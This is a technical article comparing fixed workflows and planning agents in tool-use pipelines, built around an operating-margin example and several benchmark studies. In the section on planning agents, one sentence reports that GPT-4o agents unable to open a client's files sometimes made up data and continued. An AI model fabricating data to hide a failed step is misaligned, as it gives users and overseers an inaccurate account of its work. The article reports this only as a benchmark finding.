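# Tool-Use Pipelines for Language-Model Agents: Routing, Splitting Requests, Fixed Tool Sequences and How They Fail

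## What a tool-use pipeline is

A tool-use pipeline is a software system that answers a request in stages, some carried out by a language model and the rest by ordinary code. A language model cannot open a document or query a database on its own, so developers connect it to outside programs, called tools. The pipeline first determines whether a request contains one task or several. If there are several, it splits them up, gives each to a model with suitable tools, and combines the results into one reply. Developers have built such pipelines for answering questions about company accounts, searching a firm's own documents and planning in factories.

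### The operating-margin example

Suppose a user asks, "Which company raised its operating margin more from 2024 to 2025, A or B?" Operating margin is operating income (revenue minus the costs of running the business) divided by revenue. The companies and figures in this example are invented.

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 → 2025 | 200 → 220 | 500 → 550 |
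| Operating income, 2024 → 2025 | 30 → 37.4 | 60 → 68.75 |
| Operating margin, 2024 → 2025 | 15% → 17% | 12% → 12.5% |
| Change in margin | +2.0 points | +0.5 points |

The right answer is A. But B is the bigger company and added more operating income (8.75 million against 7.4 million), so a system that compared income instead of margin would choose B.

A pipeline can answer this request in eight steps. The first step splits it into a question about A and a question about B. Each question goes to a worker, a model with its own instructions and tools that answers one sub-question. Each worker takes three steps. It finds the company's 2025 annual report, which also gives the 2024 figures, then extracts revenue and operating income for both years, and then computes the change in margin. The eighth step writes the answer.

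### Tool calls

A tool call is a structured request from a model to run an outside program, such as a search, a database query or a calculation. The result goes back to the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits the request, and other software, usually the developer's own code, carries out the operation.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, illustrates the exchange with a question about the weather. The developer gives the model a description of a tool named get_weather, which takes a location. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model returns the tool's name with "Paris" as the location. The developer's code runs the weather program and gets a temperature of 25 degrees. It then sends the model the original question, the tool call and the result, and the model writes a sentence for the user. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*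 explains that each call has an identifier, which the code must return with the matching result because a model can request several tools at once.

In the operating-margin example, a call might name the tool find_report and give company "A" and year 2025 as its arguments. The developer writes a schema, a formal description of the inputs the tool accepts, and OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's calls conform to it. Strict mode guards against a missing year or a year in the wrong format, but not against the wrong year, because a call for the 2023 report fits the schema as well as a call for the 2025 one. The model receives only the schema and the tool's output, not the program behind the tool, so if the search program returns the wrong company's report, the model can detect the error only from the report's text.

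### Planning agents and fixed workflows

Once it has a result, the model can answer or request another tool. A few lines of code can turn the model into a planning agent by repeating this exchange until it stops requesting tools. A planning agent is a model that chooses its own next step as it works, usually in a loop of reasoning, tool call and result.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this loop an influential early form, in which the agent alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text in which the model works out what to do next, an action is a command to the outside world, and an observation is what the world returns. Formally, *ReAct* adds the set of all possible texts to the agent's set of actions. Choosing a text extends the context, which the model reads before its next choice, from c<sub>t</sub> to c<sub>t+1</sub> = (c<sub>t</sub>, thought),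 but changes nothing outside the model.

For question answering, the model could take three actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar page names if the page didn't exist. "Lookup" returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given string, and "finish" ended the run with an answer. The main tests used PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, without further training. The researchers showed it a few worked examples and let it continue in the same format. A summary by Yao and Cao (2022), also titled *ReAct*, reports that on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the model succeeded in 71% of tasks with both thoughts and actions and 45% with actions alone. A recurring failure on the Wikipedia questions was that the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, so developers commonly cap the number of rounds.

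The loop is still used, but its format has changed. PaLM wrote its actions as plain text, whereas most current models return tool calls in a dedicated field of the reply. *SAGE* (Strehlow, Küster and colleagues, 2026) implements both formats and describes why the field helps. When code has to find the call in ordinary text, a model that adds extra text around it can cause the run to end early.

In a fixed workflow, a developer writes the order of the steps in code before any request arrives. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024), the usual reference for the distinction, defines workflows as systems in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Given the operating-margin request, a planning agent might fetch A's report and then B's, or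 it might look for a news article that already states both margins, so nobody knows in advance how many calls it will make. The fixed workflow finds, extracts and computes in that order every time.

Anthropic also describes five workflow patterns that it had seen in production:

- **Prompt chaining** feeds the output of one model call into the next, with optional checks in code between them.
- **Routing** classifies an input and sends it to a specialised follow-up.
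- **Parallelization** runs several model calls at once, either on separate parts of a task or on the same task several times.
- **Orchestrator-workers** has one model break a task down, delegate the parts to other models and combine what they return.
- **Evaluator-optimizer** has one model draft and another criticise, in a loop.

The operating-margin pipeline follows the orchestrator-workers pattern overall, with routing at the front and a short chain inside each worker. This pattern differs from parallelization because the model divides each request into parts, rather than the developer defining the parts beforehand. The pipeline still counts as a fixed workflow because the code controls what happens to the sub-questions after the model chooses them.

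Many systems mix the two designs. In *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff (2026) describe an assistant for a modular production system that follows a fixed overall path, including the points where a person must approve a change. Within it, each specialised agent decides how to use its tools. They rejected a fully autonomous design because nobody could predict whether a run would reach the approval points before it altered the system's model of the plant.

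### The four stages

**Routing.** The router decides which path a request takes, including whether the pipeline splits it. It receives the user's request, often with the earlier conversation. It can be a model call or a conventional classifier, a smaller program that sorts inputs into categories. AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of a mortgage assistant that sorts questions into existing mortgages, new mortgages and everything else, with one agent for each. A router can also separate simple requests from compound ones. AWS's *Introducing multi-agent collaboration capability for Amazon Bedrock (preview)* announced a mode in December 2024 that sends a simple request straight to one specialist, whose reply goes straight to the user. Only complex or unclear requests go through splitting and combining. AWS has since closed that product to new customers.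 In such a mode, "What was A's revenue in 2025?" would go straight to a specialist, while the margin comparison would be split.

The word "router" has no settled meaning. In *MonoScale* (2026), it means a component that splits the request, assigns the parts to workers and also formats the final response. "Agent" is even less settled. In a 2024 post about *Building effective agents*, Simon Willison complained that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition.

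**Decomposition.** This stage splits a request into sub-questions that workers can answer separately or in a set order. The count of eight steps treats the decision to split and the split itself as one step. Normally, a model receives the request and a short description of each available worker or data source, then returns a list of sub-questions, each with a destination. For the example, it might return "By how many percentage points did A's operating margin change from 2024 to 2025?" and the same question for B. Each sub-question has to make sense alone because the worker may receive nothing else. AWS lets developers share the whole conversation with the specialists, but warns that long histories can confuse the simpler ones.

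A **worker** receives one sub-question and returns one result. It alternates between model calls and ordinary code. Strehlow and colleagues have the model choose tools, write the call, judge whether the results are sufficient and compose the reply. The code collects the list of available tools, checks that the arguments have the right data types and runs the call.

In a fixed sequence, the model doesn't do the first of those jobs, because the code determines which tool comes next. Developers can enforce the order with a setting in OpenAI's interface that forces the model to call a named tool, so the model only fills in the arguments. OpenAI's guide also advises developers to supply any known arguments in code and to combine functions that always run in sequence. In the example, code can run the search without the model once the sub-question names the company and the years. Extraction needs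 a model because companies lay out their reports differently and use different names for the same item. The last step is arithmetic, 37.4/220 − 30/200 = 0.02, which code can do exactly.

The worker's result then goes to the next stage. Passing text or data from one stage or agent to another is called a handoff, and developers have to decide what it contains. A's worker could return "17%", "+2.0 points", or both margins with the four underlying figures and the page they came from. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), a system for questions about company filings, requires a form with separate headings for findings, supporting evidence, computations and missing data. If a fact is absent, its workers must say so and may not infer it. The workers run in parallel, and the system merges their drafts into one before the last stage begins.

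**Final answer.** The last model call receives the original request and the workers' results, and writes one reply. *FinSAgent* (2026), another system for company filings, uses a prompt with one slot for the user's question, one for the drafts, and an instruction to write a natural, flowing answer without lists. In a design like this, the model has the drafts but not the filings behind them. For the operating-margin request, it has to compare 2.0 with 0.5 and name A.

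### Two systems with this shape

LlamaIndex, an open-source library for connecting language models to documents, includes a component that works almost exactly like the example. LlamaIndex's *Router QueryEngine and SubQuestion QueryEngine* demonstrates it on a request to compare the revenue growth of Uber and Lyft from 2020 to 2021. In a run from May 2024, an OpenAI model wrote four sub-questions, one for each company and year, and the code sent each to a search engine over that company's annual report. In *SubQuestionQueryEngine*, Theja (2024) ran the same request with a Claude model and got the same four-way split. Here the workers only look up figures, and the final model call calculates the growth.

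The workers in the OpenAI run passed on figures with inconsistent units. One returned Uber's 2020 revenue as "$11,139 million" and another returned the 2021 figure as "$17,455", with no unit. Lyft's figures came back as plain dollars, although the filing reports them in thousands. The final call handled the units correctly but reported growth of about 35.4% for Lyft and 56.8% for Uber. The workers' figures give 35.7% and 56.7%, so the final call made small errors that a program would have avoided.

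Microsoft sells a pipeline of this type as part of Azure AI Search, a service for searching a company's own documents. Microsoft's *Agentic retrieval overview* gives the example of a user who wants a hotel near the beach, with airport transport and vegetarian restaurants within walking distance. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far and breaks them into smaller queries. The remaining steps are fixed. The service runs all the queries at the same time, reranks each set of results by relevance and merges the best results into one response, which also includes the sources and a log of the steps.

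The final model-written answer is optional, and a developer can pass the merged results to a different model instead. Developers can also supply their own queries rather than have the model plan them, and then everything before the final answer is ordinary search software.

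## Choosing between fixed steps and planning at run time

A developer who knows that every margin question needs a search, an extraction and a calculation can write those steps in code. A planning agent, at the other extreme, picks each step after seeing the previous result. Two designs lie between these extremes. A model can write a complete plan before the first tool call and have code carry it out, or code can fix the outline while a model decides how to carry out each step.

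All four designs should answer the operating-margin question correctly if they find both reports and the figures are final. They differ in how they handle two problems. In the first, the search for company B's 2025 annual report fails. In the second, B restates its accounts, and a corrected report raises its 2025 operating income from $68.75 million to $79.75 million. This makes B's 2025 margin 14.5% and its margin gain 2.5 percentage points, which changes the correct answer from A to B.

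### How each design copes with a missing or restated report

Code with fixed steps handles each case as its developer specified. If the search for B's report returns nothing, the code might try the quarterly reports or tell the user that the figure is missing. If the developer wrote no such branch, the run stops with an error, which is at least visible. A search program that returns its closest match may supply B's 2024 report instead, and then the extraction and arithmetic run normally on the wrong document. The restatement also causes no error, because the code fetches the original report and computes 0.5 points. Developers who work with company accounts expect restatements and can add a search for them, but fixed steps handle events that nobody anticipated poorly.

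ReWOO, which Xu, Peng and colleagues published in 2023, was an early system that wrote its plan once. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) call it an extreme stance because the model plans every action up front. Later steps need results that don't exist yet, so the plan refers to them by placeholders, such as "the revenue found in step 2". LLMCompiler, which Kim, Moon and colleagues also published in 2023, identified the dependencies between calls so that independent ones, such as the searches for A and B, could run at the same time.

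A plan of this kind can adapt to the request but not to the results of its steps. If the user writes "use B's corrected figures", the model can plan a search for the correction, which fixed code would not do. But if B's report is missing, the later steps receive an empty value. A developer can let the model replan after a failure, which brings the system partway to being a planning agent. *DynaFlow* (October 2026) is a newer version of the idea in which the model writes a small program for each request. The program can launch further agents and pass items through successive stages. The main agent has instructions to report a failure if the program cannot finish.

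An outline that leaves the model free to choose its actions within each step lets it reword the query, look for quarterly reports, or spot a corrected version among the search results. The factory assistant of Vieira da Silva and colleagues uses this kind of outline. But if the document turns out during extraction to be a summary that refers to the full report, the model can only report the problem, unless that step also includes a search tool or the code has a path back to the first step.

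A full planning agent can go back at any point. It can look for B's press release, follow up a news item about the restatement, or ask the user what to do. But it doesn't have to do any of these, and it may choose a bad workaround. *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) reports tests in which GPT-4o agents that could not open a client's files sometimes made up data and carried on.

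### The same tools with and without a fixed order

The most direct comparison of fixed workflows and planning agents is *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, June 2026), which covers 19 tasks in areas such as finance, mathematics, planning and health. Some of the tools were ordinary Python functions. Others were "pseudo-tools", which look like tools to the agent but call a language model that receives only the inputs to that step. In the fixed version, a hand-written Python function called the tools. In the planning version, the model had the same tools and chose the calls in a ReAct loop. A third version made a single model call with no tools. Every model call used DeepSeek-V3.1.

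| Share of answers correct | Fixed workflow | ReAct | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (calculations from financial tables and text) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| US income tax | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Tracking objects through a story | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Tasks in medical records | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Working out dates | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Word problems with tables | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
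| Retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Recognising geometric shapes | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Questions about a small table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Basketball league rules | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| **Average of all 19 tasks** | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| **Average cost per 100 questions** | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 |

The fixed workflow beat ReAct on 12 of the 19 tasks and cost less on all 19. On average, ReAct cost about 2.4 times as much. On FinQA, the task closest to the operating-margin example, the workflow got 75% right, compared with 32% for ReAct, at about an eighth of the cost.

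ReAct won the other seven tasks by at most nine points, and some of those leads are too small to mean much. The customer-service test had 54 cases, so a four-point lead is about two cases. The fixed workflow's biggest leads were 43 points on FinQA and 35 on income tax. Those two tasks account for just over half of the total gap. Without them, the fixed workflow averages 0.64 and ReAct averages 0.60.

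On three tasks (shapes, penguins and basketball rules), the single call beat both designs. The penguin table fits easily into a prompt, and the model answered 93% of the penguin questions without tools.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a ReWOO-style version, in which the model wrote a program of tool calls for each question before running any of them. It averaged 0.49 at a cost of $0.90 per 100 questions, which was worse than ReAct overall, but its results varied widely by task. It scored only 0.18 on FinQA, but it beat ReAct on income tax (0.43 against 0.15) and had the highest score of any version on object tracking (0.67).

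### How much of the lead is hand-tuning?

The test compares tuned fixed workflows with a planning agent whose prompt nobody had tuned. Over about six weeks, each author built and tuned workflows for one to three tasks, trying different tools, prompts and loops on validation data. The ReAct agent then received the finished tools and a default prompt.

Several of the paper's results suggest that this matters. ReAct scored 32% on FinQA, while the same model scored 62% with one call and no tools. An agent that does worse with tools than without them is probably failing to use them properly, and the paper reports that ReAct's calls often failed because of errors in syntax or meaning. It adds that hand-tuning can reduce such errors. Hand-tuning the single-call prompts raised their average score from 0.47 to 0.56, mostly because the new prompts suggested steps to follow. That gain is as large as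 the workflow's lead over ReAct.

The choice of tools also affects the results. On eight of the tasks, the authors replaced the hand-made pseudo-tools with ones that a program derived from recorded runs. ReAct's average rose from 0.44 to 0.54, close to the hand-written workflows' 0.55, but its cost rose to $11.17 per 100 questions, largely because of the basketball task.

On the other hand, a good workflow doesn't need weeks of human work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, composed workflows for the same eight tasks from the hand-made tools and revised them over several rounds. These workflows averaged 0.69. That figure is somewhat inflated, because it comes from the best round on the evaluation questions themselves and because some of the generated programs solved their puzzles in plain Python without calling a model. But the generated workflows also beat the hand-written ones on all three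 story puzzles, where no such shortcut was found.

The accuracy gap would probably shrink if someone tuned the ReAct agent as thoroughly, though nobody has shown that it would close. The cost gap seems more likely to persist, because the agent's loop makes the model reprocess a growing history before each step.

### A workflow mined from old logs

*FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) automates the building of workflows in a different way. It starts from records of past requests. Each record contains the user's question, a reference answer and a validated log of the tool calls that produced the answer.

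FlowScout first reduces each log to an ordered list of tool names. A process-mining program, which finds common patterns in event logs, then identifies which steps usually follow one another, which are alternatives, which run in parallel and which repeat. To produce a first draft of a workflow, FlowScout replaces the tool names with empty slots and adds a model call at the start to read the request and another at the end to write the answer.

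It then improves the draft by trial and error. It runs the draft on past questions, and GPT-4o reads the failures and proposes edits, such as an extra step, a branch, a retry loop or a new prompt. Every edited draft becomes a child of the draft it came from, so the drafts form a tree. To decide which one to edit next, FlowScout uses Monte Carlo tree search, which gives each child the score

Q + λ√(ln(C + 1)/(c + 1)).

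Q is the average result of the child and its descendants so far, c is the number of visits to the child, and C is the number of visits to its parent. The square root is larger for drafts that the search has rarely visited, which keeps the search from settling on a draft that scored well early. The weight λ falls over time, which shifts the search from exploring towards refining. The search ends after 30 rounds, or after five without improvement, and FlowScout keeps the draft that did best on a separate set of questions.

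The resulting workflow is only partly fixed. A model fills each slot with a suitable tool at run time, and the workflow can contain conditions. One test request was for the distance from Birmingham to Sacramento and for hotels in Sacramento. The workflow called two distance tools, a model call detected that the hotels were missing, and an optional branch then called a hotel search.

Hao and colleagues tested the workflows on questions about finance, sports, travel and weather, using GPT-4o-mini. A model graded the answers from 0 to 1. FlowScout averaged 0.74 and ReAct 0.63, and FlowScout's tool calls also matched the reference logs more closely. To measure consistency, they ran 50 questions from each area ten times each and computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. FlowScout's coefficient was 62% lower than ReAct's. FlowScout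 also scored higher with DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.72 against 0.57 on finance questions).

However, FlowScout took 22.8 seconds per question, 24% longer than AFlow, an earlier workflow generator, and twice as long as ReAct. Fixing the order of the steps saves money only if it removes model calls. Kumar and colleagues found lower costs, but their workflows often replaced model calls with plain Python, whereas FlowScout's added model calls for planning, judging and combining results.

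The comparison is also uneven because FlowScout learned from hundreds of solved examples and ReAct from none. In finance, FlowScout used 467 records for the search and 187 to choose the winner, and the search took more than 15 hours. A new service has no such records. None of the tasks needed more than six tool calls, so longer jobs remain untested.

### What companies use

Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), the best available survey of deployed systems, used workflows with a fixed structure. The interviews and a survey of practitioners took place between April and November 2025. One team's system, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, but an agent chooses how to complete each step. Only one of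 the 20 systems explored without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated environment with automatic tests.

Among the surveyed systems in production or on trial, 68% ran at most 10 steps before a human stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. The teams wanted control, reliability and expert oversight. They limited steps because the problems were complex, a planning model's behavior varies between runs, and long runs take time. Systems serving outside customers had particularly tight restrictions.

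The survey doesn't prove that fixed workflows perform better, because it didn't compare two designs on the same job. Its interviews began in the researchers' own professional network and covered only systems that had reached production or a trial, so it can't show how often either design failed earlier. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark for their system, so many of them could not have measured whether a planning agent would do better. Some workflows copied an existing business procedure, whose steps were already in order. The step counts don't prove that fixed workflows are better either, since a planning agent can also stop for approval after ten steps it chose itself.

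The models have changed too. The interviewed teams used systems such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are far behind those of late 2026. The survey still shows that people held responsible for a system's mistakes will accept a less capable system if it is more predictable.

### The case for planning

The usual argument for planning at run time is that an agent can respond to results nobody foresaw. In *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications*, for example, Liu, Abulawi and colleagues (2025) asked a ReAct agent to build a neural network that predicts when the surface of a nuclear fuel rod stops shedding heat efficiently. The agent's evaluation script crashed because it passed a two-dimensional array to a plotting function that expected one dimension. The agent read the error log, found the cause, corrected the script and finished the job.

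Yet the fixed alternative in the same study did about as well. A supervisor program moved through writing, training and evaluation in a set order, with a separate model call to repair any script that failed. It recovered from a wrong file path, though nobody had foreseen that mistake. Over ten runs each, both systems finished every time and produced models of similar accuracy, with average errors of 250.4 and 251.1 kilowatts per square metre. The fixed sequence used 11,287 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text) per run, and the ReAct agent used 35,311. The two systems also had different numbers of agents, so the order of the steps may not explain the whole difference. Still, a general repair loop inside a fixed sequence can handle many unexpected errors.

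Such a loop can't help when the next task depends on what the last result means. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) describes agents on supercomputers that start with a broad goal and decide which code to inspect, which jobs to launch and what evidence to collect. Fault diagnosis is similar. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tests agents on failures in cloud software. On one system, the coding agent Codex found the cause in 86% of cases and plain ReAct in 81%. Codex collected complete supporting evidence in 83% of cases, compared with 68% for ReAct, but it used 2.3 times as many tokens.

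Planning at run time also saves engineering time. A ReAct loop needs little more than a set of tools and a prompt, while a fixed workflow needs someone who knows the procedure and has time to refine it. At the prices Kumar and colleagues paid, the fixed workflow saved about one cent per question, or roughly $9,600 per million questions. For a service with modest traffic, that wouldn't pay for many weeks of a developer's work, so the workflow would be worth building only if it were more accurate or predictable. The saving would be larger with more expensive models.

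Better models may shift the balance further toward planning at run time, and software repair is the best example. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Agentless, a 2024 system with three fixed stages (locate the bug, repair it, validate the repair), worked better than an agent that planned for itself. Since then, developers have widely adopted tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which run in a loop and replan as results come in. As with workflows, adoption doesn't prove that a design works better, but programmers probably wouldn't have switched to one that solved fewer of their problems.

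An agent that plans at run time can make more tool calls with a stronger model. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), a ReAct agent made about 30 calls per task with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and seven with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025. Its calls succeeded more often with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Newer tests mostly compare ways of planning. *Prefix Executability* (October 2026) tested several methods on simulated airline and retail customer service. With GPT-5.4, a ReAct agent that worked from a written plan had the highest success rate, 51%. With GPT-4.1, a different planning method came first, also at 51%, and with Llama-4 three methods tied at 18%. Plain ReAct was best at getting the intermediate steps right with both GPT models, though it didn't finish the most tasks. The paper doesn't claim these differences are statistically significant.

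*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026) reports larger differences between plain ReAct and a version that had to search among alternatives. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the search version raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 44% to 92%. Running ReAct three times and having a judge pick the best run reached only 53%, so the extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. On Mind2Web, a set of tasks on websites, both versions succeeded in about 6% of tasks. Structure around a 2026 model can evidently still help a great deal, depending on the environment. Neither paper tests a hand-written workflow, so they don't show whether the eight-point lead on DeepSeek-V3.1 would hold with a newer model.

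### A plan in the prompt is only advice

Many developers write the steps into the agent's prompt instead of into code. The result looks like a fixed workflow, but the model can depart from it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu and colleagues measured how often models did so in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an agent that repairs software bugs. The runs used GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan told the agent to navigate to the faulty code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch.

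Their measure of compliance is the cube root of three fractions multiplied together:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)<sup>1/3</sup>.

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at all, and order is the share that first occur in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 when the agent adds phases from outside the plan. An agent that navigates, patches and submits without testing anything has a coverage of 2/4, an order of 2/4 and a fidelity of 1, for a combined score of about 0.63.

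Compliance with the plan varied a lot between models. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added extra ones. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs but followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which looks more like judgement than carelessness. When the researchers told the agents to patch before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small still reproduced it first.

All four models solved fewer bugs without the plan and more when the prompt repeated it every five steps. Removing one phase hurt results more than removing the whole plan, although part of that effect came from DeepSeek-R1, which produced malformed tool calls in 349 runs without the reproduction phase. Even a sound plan could lead to failure. Some agents wrote a faulty test for the bug, then repeatedly patched the code and failed, and solved the same bug only when no plan asked for the test.

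The "no plan" baseline is also not fully neutral, since the agents still followed parts of the standard plan, presumably because of their training. *The Default Trap* (2026) examines another influence on an agent's default behavior, the order in which it sees the records of a customer's account.

More detailed instructions can still help. Milsom gave a GPT-4o agent 12 wealth-management tasks in two versions, one with a short brief and one with explicit steps, file locations and output formats. The agent passed 49.0% of the graders' checkpoints with the short briefs and 69.4% with the detailed ones, at slightly lower cost. Tasks that depended on messages and coordination between programs didn't improve. The detailed briefs also contained more information, so less freedom doesn't explain all of the gain. A prompt that lists "find, extract, compute" makes the operating-margin worker likely to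 follow that order, but only code guarantees it.

### Recording a successful run

Another way to get a fixed sequence is to let an agent solve the task once and then repeat what it did. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for scheduled jobs, such as logging the weather every half hour. On the first run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does the job while the system records each tool call and its result. The system discards the recording if a result contains an error message. It also discards the recording if the agent edited part of an existing file, because the same edit might not fit the file's contents next time. Otherwise, it replaces the values that will change, such as the time and the weather, with placeholders. Later runs fill in the placeholders and make the same calls without a model.

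A three-step weather job took 0.90 seconds in replay instead of 7.82, and 100 replays all made the same calls in the same order. For a job that runs every half hour, the system needs 1,050 tokens in the first month instead of 720,000. The claimed 99% success rate is less well supported, because the paper assumes that every replay of a correct recording succeeds and gives no table of measured success rates.

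Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings have no branches and that nothing checks the output. A mediocre first run stays in use until someone records a new one. A replayed search for B's accounts could keep fetching the original report long after the restatement. Companies' reports also vary too much for a replay to extract the figures.

Kumar and colleagues use recordings more cautiously. A strong coding model takes the recorded inputs and outputs of one step and writes a Python function to replace it. If the function returns no answer, the original model call runs instead. They keep the function only if it rarely gives a wrong answer on held-out examples. With Claude Opus 4.6 writing the code, 12 pseudo-tools in 7 of 13 tasks could be at least partly replaced.

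### When each design fits

Fixed steps suit requests that share a procedure, arrive in large numbers and go wrong in ways that a developer can list. They also suit work in which a person must approve or explain each action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to start with workflows and move to agents only when a task needs dynamic routing or open-ended exploration. That is good advice for a team that already knows the procedure, but a team that doesn't may do better to run a planning agent first and use its logs to design the workflow.

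Having the model write the whole plan once, at the start, makes sense when requests vary but their parts hardly depend on one another. For example, to compare five companies on three measures, a model can list all 15 look-ups in advance and code can run them together. This design performed poorly on average with DeepSeek-V3.1, which is a reason to let the model replan when a look-up fails.

Planning agents best suit diagnosis, research and software repair, where each finding changes the next question. They are safest where mistakes are reversible and something outside the model, such as software tests, can verify the result. If a wrong action would affect a customer or change a live database, the developer needs approval points and therefore at least a fixed outline of the steps.

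The operating-margin pipeline needs a fixed order of steps, with some freedom in the first step, the search. Extraction and arithmetic always come after the search, so code can enforce that order. B's report may be missing or exist in two versions, so the model should have several ways to search, a limit on attempts, and permission to answer "not found".

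## When splitting a request helps and when it hurts

A single agent could also handle the whole operating-margin request, first for A and then for B. By the time it opened B's report, its context would hold A's report and every earlier tool call, and models tend to make more mistakes as their context grows. Two workers avoid this because each starts with a fresh context. But a handoff can lose information. If the workers return only the 2025 margins, "17%" and "12.5%", the final-answer stage can't determine which margin rose more.

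In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (October 2026), Anchan and Sen express these two drawbacks in the same units and work out when one exceeds the other.

### The two costs in a worked example

Their example is a ledger that an agent checks one transaction at a time. The job succeeds only if every step does, and the model assumes that steps fail independently, so the chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. To turn the product into a sum, they use the log-loss of a step,

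g = −ln(1 − ε),

where ε is the probability that the step fails. A log-loss of 0.02 means a failure rate of about 2%. If the log-losses of all steps add up to G, the chance of success is e<sup>−G</sup>.

The values in the example are plausible guesses, not measurements. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400. The log-loss of a step is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in the context. At step t, a single agent therefore has 1,000 + 400t tokens in its context and a log-loss of 0.007 + 0.002t. That is 0.009 at the first step and 0.207 at the hundredth, where the agent fails almost one time in five. Over L steps, the total is

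G<sub>single</sub> = 0.008L + 0.001L².

The alternative is a chain in which a new agent takes over after every transaction and starts from a 300-token summary. The first agent has no summary and costs 0.009. Each later agent has 1,000 + 300 + 400 = 1,700 tokens in its context, which gives a log-loss of 0.0105. The handoff adds 0.02 for information that the summary leaves out, so each later step costs 0.0305:

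G<sub>chain</sub> = 0.009 + 0.0305(L − 1).

Subtracting one from the other gives

G<sub>single</sub> − G<sub>chain</sub> = 0.001(L − 1)(L − 21.5),

which first becomes positive at L = 22. From the 12th transaction on, each step costs the single agent more than it costs the chain, but the chain needs ten more steps to make up for the handoffs it has already paid for.

| Transactions | One agent | New agent for every transaction | New agent for every five |
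|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 21 | 54.4% | 53.8% | 68.9% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

The last column, calculated from the same formulas, shows that handing off after every transaction is wasteful. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), where h is the log-loss per handoff, λ the log-loss per token and k the number of tokens added per step. Here that is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5. Agents that each do five steps start to outperform the single agent at eight transactions, so the figure of 22 applies only to agents that do one step each.

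The result also depends heavily on the penalties for handoffs and context length. If the handoff penalty is 0.05 instead of 0.02, the one-step chain isn't better until 52 transactions. If context length has no effect on accuracy, the one-step chain is never better. In MAKER, a system that solved a million-step puzzle, handoffs lose almost nothing because they pass on the complete state of the puzzle.

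The operating-margin request has only three steps per company, but an annual report adds far more than 400 tokens. A single agent would keep A's report in its context while working on B, unless the developer's code removed the report once the agent had the figures. In Anchan and Sen's model, clearing the context this way counts as splitting the task. The gain comes from the shorter context, which a developer can get with or without a second agent.

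### A test on generated ledgers

Anchan and Sen then measured both drawbacks for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, with its reasoning set to low. They generated ledgers that mixed deposits, withdrawals and fees with entries that referred to earlier ones, such as the release of a hold placed three to twelve steps before. One system processed the whole ledger in a single conversation. In the other, each agent processed five transactions and then wrote a note of about 300 tokens listing the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions.

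In the single-agent runs, the share of steps that failed rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. To measure the handoff penalty, the researchers ran twelve transactions, then processed the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. After they corrected for context length, the penalty was 0.036 per handoff. From these measurements, they predicted that the chain would overtake the single agent at 10 transactions. They compared the two systems at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with 100 ledgers at each length.

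| Transactions | One agent: predicted | One agent: observed | Chain: predicted | Chain: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These rates leave out the fee steps, because a fee depends on the balance and one early error makes every later fee wrong. The chain also got the final balance right more often than the single agent at every length, with 64% correct against 49% at 20 transactions. At that length it generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in its notes. At 100 transactions both generated about the same number of tokens, but the single agent processed ten times as many input tokens as the chain because it reprocessed its history at each step.

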